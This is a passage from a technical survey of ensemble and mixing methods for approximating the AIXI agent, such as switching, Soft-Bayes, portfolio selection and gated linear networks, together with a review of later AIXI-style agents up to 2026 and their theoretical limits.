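| Switching | Best sequence of models with $m$ switches | $(m+1)(\log_2 \lvert M\rvert + \log_2 n)$ | $\lvert M\rvert$ | $\lvert M\rvert$ |
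| Convex mixing by gradient steps | Best fixed blend | $3\lvert M\rvert\sqrt{n}/(\varepsilon \ln 2)$ | $\lvert M\rvert \log \lvert M\rvert$ | $\lvert M\rvert$ |
| Convex mixing by Online Newton Step | Best fixed blend | $O(\log n)$ | $\lvert M\rvert^2$ plus a quadratic program | $\lvert M\rvert^2$ |

As summarized in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard, 2022), the constant hidden in the last bound, for Online Newton Step, is proportional to the number of models and to the largest possible gradient. That gradient can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$, so a small $\varepsilon$ weakens both mixing guarantees.

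### Checking the argument

The following points do not appear in the 2012 paper. They are derived here from its definitions.

The paper's value for $D$ is too large. Two sets of weights are farthest apart when each puts all its weight on a different model, as in (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the distance between them is then $\sqrt{2}$ however many models there are. With $D = \sqrt{2}$ and suitably smaller steps, the same theorem gives a bound of $3\sqrt{2|M|n}/(\varepsilon \ln 2)$. This is the same as the paper's bound for two models, half of it for eight and a tenth of it for 200.

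The paper also states that the loss is 1-exp-concave, which is true with natural logarithms but not with bits, the unit the paper uses. If $p$ is the probability that the blend gave the percept, then $e^{-\alpha \ell} = p^{\alpha/\ln 2}$, which is concave only for $\alpha$ up to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The error changes the constants for Online Newton Step but not the logarithmic growth.

A more serious problem is that the paper assumes every model is ε-positive, but ends by proposing to combine several copies of FAC-CTW, which is not. FAC-CTW is built from KT estimators, which assign an ever smaller probability to a symbol that has not yet occurred. After 1,000 zeros and no ones, the estimate for a 1 is 1/2002, and it approaches 0 as the zeros continue. If the percepts never change, this happens at every node on the active path, so averaging over the trees does not prevent it. The two mixing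 bounds therefore do not cover the proposed combination. The bounds for averaging and switching do, because they need no lower limit on the probabilities.

A simple repair is to blend a small uniform share into each model,

$$\tilde\rho(x \mid h) = (1 - \delta)\, \rho(x \mid h) + \frac{\delta}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible percepts. Every percept now has a probability of at least $\delta/N$. The repair adds at most $-\log_2(1-\delta)$ bits per percept, which is about 0.0145 bits if $\delta$ is 1%.

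The repair makes the theorem valid again, but the bound is weak. For single bits and a share of 1%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, and the bound for two models allows almost 55,000 extra bits after 1,000 steps. The bound is much weaker for whole percepts, because $\varepsilon$ can never exceed $1/N$. A Pacman percept has 24 bits, so $N$ is about 16.8 million, and the bound for two models is at least 145 million times $\sqrt{n}$. An implementation could avoid this by blending one bit at a time, which is how FAC-CTW predicts.

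### Soft-Bayes

The dependence on $\varepsilon$ partly reflects a real weakness of gradient steps. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019; first presented in 2017) gives a sequence on which gradient steps fail. It uses two models that always disagree, each giving a single symbol a probability of one. The first model is wrong throughout the first half, and then the two take turns being right. With large steps, the projection can put all the weight on one model just before that model gives the next symbol a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. With very small steps, the algorithm barely learns. Orseau and colleagues considered the uniform share as a repair for exponentiated gradient, a related method. With the best choice of $\delta$, the guaranteed redundancy grows as $n^{3/4}$, worse than $\sqrt{n}$.

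Their own algorithm, Soft-Bayes, needs no assumption about the models' probabilities. Its update is

$$w_{t+1}^\rho = w_t^\rho \left(1 - \eta + \eta\, \frac{\rho(x_t \mid h_t)}{p_t}\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the blend gave the latest percept and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. With a smaller $\eta$, each weight moves only part of the way, and no weight can rise by more than $\eta$ in one step. After a 1 in the example, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.46). The weights always add up to 1, so there is no projection, and the work per percept is proportional to $|M|$.

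With a learning rate chosen for the length of the data, the redundancy against the best fixed blend is at most $2\sqrt{n|M| \ln |M|} + \ln |M|$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the alternating example, this bound is about 108 bits at 1,000 steps, compared with 2,737 for gradient steps. The guaranteed advantage over averaging begins after about 24 steps instead of 13,800. If the length is unknown, a falling learning rate gives a bound whose main term is about 1.4 times as large.

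When one model is clearly the best, Soft-Bayes with a low learning rate finds it more slowly than Bayes' rule would. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest using the switching method to combine the individual models with a Soft-Bayes blend of them. The overhead is then logarithmic while one model is best, and grows with the square root of time only when a blend is needed. According to *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* (2024), a blog post on approximating AIXI's predictor without the actions, the best learning rate is 1 if the model class contains the true environment, and otherwise the rate should fall over time. A practical agent usually needs the falling rate, since its models only approximate its surroundings.

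### Portfolio selection

Learning to blend under logarithmic loss is mathematically the same problem as online portfolio selection, in which an investor divides their money among several assets each day. Each asset stands for a model, and its value is multiplied each day by the probability the model assigned to what happened. The investor's final wealth, as a fraction of the starting amount, is then the probability the blend assigned to the whole sequence. Bayesian averaging corresponds to buying assets once and holding them, while a fixed blend corresponds to restoring the same proportions every day. In the alternating example, holding for two days leaves 9% of the money, and rebalancing leaves 25%.

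Thomas Cover proposed the Universal Portfolios algorithm for this problem in 1991. It averages over all possible portfolios, weighted by the wealth each would have earned so far. Its redundancy is at most $(d-1)\ln(n+1)$ nats for $d$ assets, without any assumption about $\varepsilon$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the example, the bound is 10 bits. The average is an integral over $d-1$ dimensions, which is easy to compute for two models, but Jézéquel and colleagues put the fastest known implementation for the general case at roughly $d^4 n^{14}$ operations per step. The 2012 paper had already noted that averaging over all weights would be computationally practical only under more restrictive assumptions about the models.

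Researchers have since looked for a method that is both fast and near-optimal. A natural candidate picks the portfolio that minimizes past loss plus a penalty that keeps every share above zero. Van Erven, Van der Hoeven and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problem*, asked whether this would work. Zimmert, Agarwal and Kale (2022), in *Pushing the Efficiency-Regret Pareto Frontier for Online Learning of Portfolios*, proved that this method's overhead can grow exponentially with the number of assets. Jézéquel and colleagues added a second penalty to obtain VB-FTRL, which approximates Cover's algorithm.

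*Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) names two methods as the best available trade-offs between redundancy and speed when the gradients are unbounded. VB-FTRL has redundancy $O(d \log n)$ and takes $O(d^2 n)$ operations per step. AdaMix+DONS (Mhammedi and Rakhlin, 2022) has redundancy $O(d^2 \log^5 n)$ and takes $O(d^3 \log^2 n)$ operations per step.

Neither VB-FTRL nor AdaMix+DONS suits a long-lived agent very well. With ten models and a million steps, and ignoring constants, a single step of VB-FTRL takes about 100 million operations. AdaMix+DONS is much faster, but its bound is about 50 million nats, or 50 per step. Soft-Bayes has a bound of about 9,600 nats and needs only a few operations per model at each step. The Soft-Bayes bound grows faster than the AdaMix+DONS bound in the long run, but is more useful over a million steps.

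If the models are ε-positive, Online Newton Step is still an option, and it now takes less computation. Wang, Zhao and Zhou's *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) introduces LightONS, a variant that delays the computationally demanding projections until they are necessary. It keeps the $O(d \log n)$ bound, and its extra work is equivalent to only about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ projections. Over a million steps, that is roughly 3,700 projections instead of up to a million.

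Zhang and colleagues also combine blending with switching by adding a fixed-share step, like the one in the switching method, to Cover's algorithm. If the best blend changes $S$ times, the redundancy is $O(d(1+S)\log(dn))$. They prove that no algorithm can keep the redundancy this low against every blend that drifts gradually.

### Gated linear networks

The methods so far blend probabilities directly, so the result always lies between the lowest and the highest prediction. If two models with independent evidence both give a 1 a probability of 0.9, a convex mixture cannot go above 0.9. Geometric mixing can. It converts each probability $p_i$ to its log-odds, adds these up with weights $w_i$, and converts the result back:

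$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i \ln \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weights may be negative and need not add up to 1. With a weight of 1 for each model, two predictions of 0.9 become 0.988. But a single model with a positive weight can pull the blend close to zero if its own prediction is close to zero. The bound on the gradient is smaller than in convex mixing, because it grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 6.9 and $1/\varepsilon$ is 1,000.

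Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks*, built neural networks out of geometric mixers. They chose geometric mixing mainly because it had outperformed linear mixing in data compression. Each neuron blends the predictions from the layer below and has several sets of weights. A fixed rule, the gate, selects which set to use based on the input. Every neuron predicts the final target itself and learns from its own loss, so the network doesn't need to pass errors back through its layers as ordinary neural networks do. The PAQ compressors are a special case of this design.

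Lower layers usually predict better at first and higher layers later, so Veness and colleagues used the 2012 switching method to combine all the neurons' predictions. A drawback of local learning is that the neurons do not coordinate. In one simple task from the paper, the right answer depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. For one choice of gates, gradient steps leave the network at chance (50%), although weights that solve the task exist.

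The team tested the networks on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. A separate network predicted each pixel from the earlier ones. After a single pass through the data, the average code length on the test images was 79.0 nats, or 114 bits. This matched the best model of the time that gave exact probabilities and had trained on the data repeatedly. The networks were still learning during the test, but *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) reported 80.74 nats with learning switched off, so most of the performance came from what the networks had learned beforehand. Mixing was only part of the method, since each network started from up to 600 simple predictors and its gates used patterns that the team had designed for images.

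## Later agents and what they show about AIXI, 2012 to 2026

Nobody appears to have built the agent that the 2012 paper proposed, in which MC-AIXI plans with several copies of FAC-CTW that each use a different context. Scopus, a citation database, lists only six citations of *On ensemble techniques for AIXI approximation*. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter described their experiments as the only non-trivial ones on AIXI apart from those with MC-AIXI-CTW. Later agents extended CTW in other ways, though one of them combines a changing set of predictors.

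### Questions about the history

The 2010 paper on MC-AIXI-CTW had suggested that context trees could branch on yes-or-no questions about the history instead of on the latest bits. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, built an agent of this kind, Φ-AIXI-CTW. A designer supplies a large set of questions in a formal logic, such as whether the observed infection rate is above a certain level. To shorten the list, the agent takes many random samples of eight questions, removes from each sample the questions that do not help to identify when a particular reward is likely, and keeps the ones that survive most often. CTW then averages over the trees that use the remaining questions, and the agent plans with ρUCT.

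The main test was a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them, in a network taken from email data. Each person is in one of four stages of infection and has one of three levels of immunity, so there are more than $10^{1200}$ possible states. The agent sees only test results, and many people are untested. In each cycle it can do nothing, or vaccinate or quarantine a fraction of the population, ranked by how central they are in the network. Positive tests, vaccinations and quarantines all reduce the reward, and ending the epidemic earns 2 points per person.

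With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. With a strong one, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only occasionally. U-Tree and a similar method, PARSS-DT, had the same list of questions but did not improve.

### Models that arrive while the agent runs

The closest successor to the 2012 proposal is DynamicHedgeAIXI, which Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) introduced in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*. It combines several predictive models of the kind used in Φ-AIXI-CTW, and a human operator gives it new ones as it runs. Once the agent reaches its computing limits, each new model replaces an old one. The agent runs a separate tree search with each model to estimate the total reward that would follow each action. It then averages these estimates by the models' weights and takes the action with the highest result.

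The weights follow Bayes' rule but depend only on how well each model has predicted the rewards. A new model has no record, so the algorithm gives it the record of the whole ensemble up to that point. This means the new model starts with a share of at least $1/N$ of the total weight, where $N$ is the number of models the agent has ever had. It also means the ensemble's code length for the later rewards exceeds the new model's by at most $\log_2 N$ bits, with $N$ counted at the end of the run. For 20 models this is 4.3 bits, while the 2012 switching bound would allow about 21 bits for each switch in a run of 80,000 cycles.

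However, the guarantee covers only sequences of models in which every change is to a model that has just arrived. If two models are present from the start and the better one keeps changing, the method adapts as slowly as plain averaging.

The paper's main theorem concerns the agent's estimates of future reward. It assumes that the percepts come from a sequence of the agent's models with $k$ changes, where $k$ is at least 1. If $H$ is the planning horizon and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, the squared differences between the agent's estimates and those of the current true model add up to at most

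$$4kH^3 r_{\max}^2 \ln N$$

in expectation. With one change, a horizon of 10, rewards of at most 1 and 20 models, the limit is about 12,000. The theorem therefore ensures an average squared error below 1 only after 12,000 cycles, and it puts no limit on the reward that the agent loses through poor actions.

In the experiments, the team simulated the human operator. Every 4,000 cycles, a new model was trained on the preceding 4,000 cycles and replaced the model with the lowest weight. Useful questions made up 5% of the total at first, and their share rose by five percentage points with each new model. The team compared the agent with U-Tree, PARSS-DT and a simpler ensemble in which a new model takes the weight of the one it replaces. On the epidemic and a small taxi game, both ensembles did far better than the tree-growing methods, and DynamicHedgeAIXI learned faster than the simpler ensemble.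 In rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough, U-Tree was more stable, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally.

These results support the rule for newcomers more than they support combining models. None of the rivals was a single predictor with access to all the questions, so the tests don't show whether DynamicHedgeAIXI needed an ensemble. It also plans differently from AIXI, which uses the whole mixture and can therefore value an action for revealing which model is right. In DynamicHedgeAIXI, each model's plan assumes that model is already right, so an action gains no extra value from telling the models apart.

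A more recent agent, AIQI-CTW, uses several CTW predictors but does not blend them. They directly estimate the total reward over the next $H$ cycles, without an environment model or tree search, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The correct total is available only $H$ cycles later, so the agent uses $H$ predictors in rotation. The correct total for each predictor's last estimate is then available before its next turn.

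In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee found that this agent did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 grid when both had the same computing time. The time limit restricted MC-AIXI-CTW to 200 simulations per move in rock-paper-scissors and only 40 in the grid. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

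### Why AIXI itself needs no ensemble

In theory, AIXI gains almost nothing from the 2012 methods. Averaging, switching or blending computable models by a computable rule gives another computable environment model, and the universal mixture already has a term for it. If $\nu$ is the ensemble, its weight there is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so the bound for averaging gives

$$-\log_2 \xi_U(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \le K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

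This property, called dominance, holds for all actions and percepts. AIXI's predictor needs at most $K(\nu)$ bits more than the ensemble, however long the agent lives. A program for the ensemble is little longer than the programs for its models plus a short rule for combining them. If that program is 100,000 bits long, AIXI's predictor needs at most 0.1 extra bits per cycle on average over the first million cycles.

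MC-AIXI-CTW has no such protection, because its mixture covers only suffix trees of bounded depth. A predictor that changes from one tree to another at cycle 10,000 is not in that class, and neither is a blend of trees that read different kinds of context. Hutter's general bound, which Yang-Zhao and colleagues restate in their 2022 paper, makes the cost of leaving models out explicit. For a true environment $\mu$ and a mixture over a class $M$, the expected squared prediction errors add up to at most

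$$\min_{\rho \in M} \left\{ \ln \frac{1}{w_0^\rho} + D_n(\mu \,\|\, \rho) \right\}$$

where $D_n$ is the expected extra code length of model $\rho$ compared with the truth, in nats. The starting weight $w_0^\rho$ adds a fixed amount. If the class contains the true environment, $D_n$ is zero for that model. Otherwise it may grow for as long as the agent runs, and more data will not stop it. An ensemble can help by adding predictors for which $D_n$ grows more slowly.

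### Perfect prediction with a poor reward

All these bounds concern the percepts that follow the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent has two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, and lever B always gives 1. The agent has two models that predict the same reward for A, but the optimistic model predicts 1 for B and the pessimistic model predicts 0. The optimistic model has 5% of the weight, and the agent plans 12 cycles ahead.

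Pulling A throughout earns 6 points. Trying B once and then using whichever lever is better earns an expected 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 5.5, or about 5.8 points. The agent therefore pulls A, learns nothing about B, and faces the same choice in the next cycle, so it pulls A forever and earns half of what it could. Both models give every percept a probability of 1, so the code length and the redundancy are zero and the weights never change. Switching or mixing would not help, because these methods also compare models only by their predictions.

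A longer horizon would solve the problem here. If the agent plans $m$ cycles ahead, it tries B when the optimistic model has a weight above $1/(m+1)$, so 20 cycles would be enough. MC-AIXI-CTW's horizons in 2011 were 12 cycles or fewer, and its designers made it explore through random moves. With Kim and Lee's settings, it still moved at random about 95% of the time in rock-paper-scissors at the end of its 5,000-cycle learning phase, and about 61% of the time in the 4×4 grid. In the epidemic tests, Φ-AIXI-CTW's rate of random moves never fell below 3%.

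Aslanides and colleagues survey less wasteful ways to explore. Thompson sampling draws one model at random according to the current weights, acts as if that model were true for a planning horizon, and then draws again. In the lever example, it would draw the optimistic model after 20 attempts on average, try B and find that it is the better lever. BayesExp follows AIXI's rule until the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, and then explores for a full horizon. The threshold falls over time, so BayesExp would also eventually try B.

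The team also ran experiments with these agents in small mazes with reward dispensers. The agent loses 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, and a dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability. The agent can sense adjacent walls but cannot tell a dispenser from an empty tile. The agents used models designed for these mazes instead of CTW, which makes it easier to study exploration separately from the difficulty of learning a general predictor.

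Crude approximations are only one reason the agents need random moves. Aslanides and colleagues use a standard called weak asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's average shortfall from the best possible policy to go to zero in every environment of the class. Thompson sampling and BayesExp meet it, but AIXI in general does not. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines another sense in which AIXI is optimal, namely that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. An agent that maximises this average may give up on lever B even in a world where B is better.

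### The prior and the designer

The outcome in the lever example depends on the 5% weight. AIXI's weights come from program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal machine, much as the length of ordinary software depends on the programming language. Changing the machine alters every length by at most a constant. The effect on prediction shrinks over time, because a fixed number of bits is spread over a growing history, but the effect on action can last forever.

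Suppose that under another pessimistic model, a single pull of lever B permanently ends all rewards, and that the choice of machine gives this model more than half of the weight. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. The expected reward from pulling B is below 0.5 per cycle, even if every other model predicts the maximum of 1. AIXI will therefore never pull B, at any horizon, and so will never receive a percept that is evidence against the pessimistic model.

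Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that some universal priors have this kind of effect, and called them dogmatic. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the result refuted a conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, and adding a good exploration method such as Thompson sampling can reduce the problem. But exploration is also dangerous, because one pull of B might really end all rewards.

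AIXI's universal prior gives every computable environment some weight, which evidence can raise if the agent gathers any. In a practical agent, the designer's choices replace that prior and can give a model zero weight, which no amount of evidence can raise.

The epidemic experiments show how much depends on these choices. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced their method of selecting questions with a standard one, random forests, the agent's average reward fell during training. Even with their own method, the agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. The answers to the 1,489 questions did not contain enough information for it to discover this. In the 2023 paper, Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DynamicHedgeAIXI shifts much of the burden of learning to the human expert.

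### An agent outside its world

AIXI's definition places the agent outside its environment. The agent sends actions and receives percepts, but nothing in the environment can alter its program or interrupt its calculations. The approximations keep this separation. FAC-CTW's probabilities for the next percept always sum to 1, so MC-AIXI-CTW cannot represent the possibility that an action will destroy its computer and no percept will follow.

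AIXI's prediction bound requires a computable environment but allows any sequence of actions, because AIXI predicts only its percepts. If it also had to predict its own actions, the bound would no longer apply, since an uncomputable rule chooses those actions and the mixture may contain no program that generates them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which has this difficulty because it treats actions and percepts as a single sequence from the universal distribution. They consider it the most direct way to adapt AIXI to an agent that is part of its world, and they use it to turn informal criticisms of AIXI into formal results.

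Wyeth and Hutter see more promise in reflective AIXI. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent with such an oracle can have a correct model of its own behaviour among its hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program with access to random numbers could approach this agent's behaviour by running for longer. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself.

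Another variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own future behaviour and looks only one step ahead for a better action. Kim and Lee proved that it comes within any chosen distance of optimal behaviour if it keeps taking a small proportion of random actions. Their proof replaced an earlier one that relied on unjustified assumptions. They proved the same result for AIQI, the ideal agent behind AIQI-CTW.

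The AIQI theorem does not explain AIQI-CTW's results. Its proof requires a class of predictors that includes the correct predictions for the agent's own behaviour, and bounded context trees generally do not provide such a class. The proof also requires more predictors in the rotation than the experiments used.

### Credit for the working agents

Hutter wrote in 2012 that working approximations were "finally muting earlier critique that UAI is only a theory". UAI, or universal artificial intelligence, is the theory built around AIXI. In 2022, Yang-Zhao and colleagues called their epidemic results strong evidence that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents. But in the same paper they wrote that it was still an open question whether anyone can build a good practical approximation.

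A sceptic could credit CTW and tree search rather than AIXI. Hutter described MC-AIXI-CTW as a combination of ideas from data compression and game search, and CTW is five years older than AIXI. The experiments partly support this view. In most of the 2011 domains, a planner that looked only one step ahead before moving at random did about as well as tree search. AIQI-CTW kept CTW but dropped the search and the environment model, and it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time.

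On the other hand, CTW is a Bayesian average that favours simple models, so it applies AIXI's principle of prediction to a much smaller class of models. The idea of combining such a predictor with a search over future actions also came from AIXI. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require an experiment that replaces CTW with an equally accurate predictor that is not a Bayesian average and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged.

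Even if the theory explains the success with CTW, that success is little evidence of how AIXI would perform in harder environments. *From AGI to ASI* points out that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation. MC-AIXI-CTW improves in a narrower sense. More simulations bring it closer to the best plan under its own mixture, and deeper trees enlarge that mixture, but at any fixed depth the mixture leaves out some very simple environments. For example, a short program can output 1 at every cycle whose number is a perfect square and 0 at all others. The growing gaps between the 1s eventually exceed the depth of any context tree. After that, the context before each 1 contains only zeros, so the tree cannot predict when the 1 will come.
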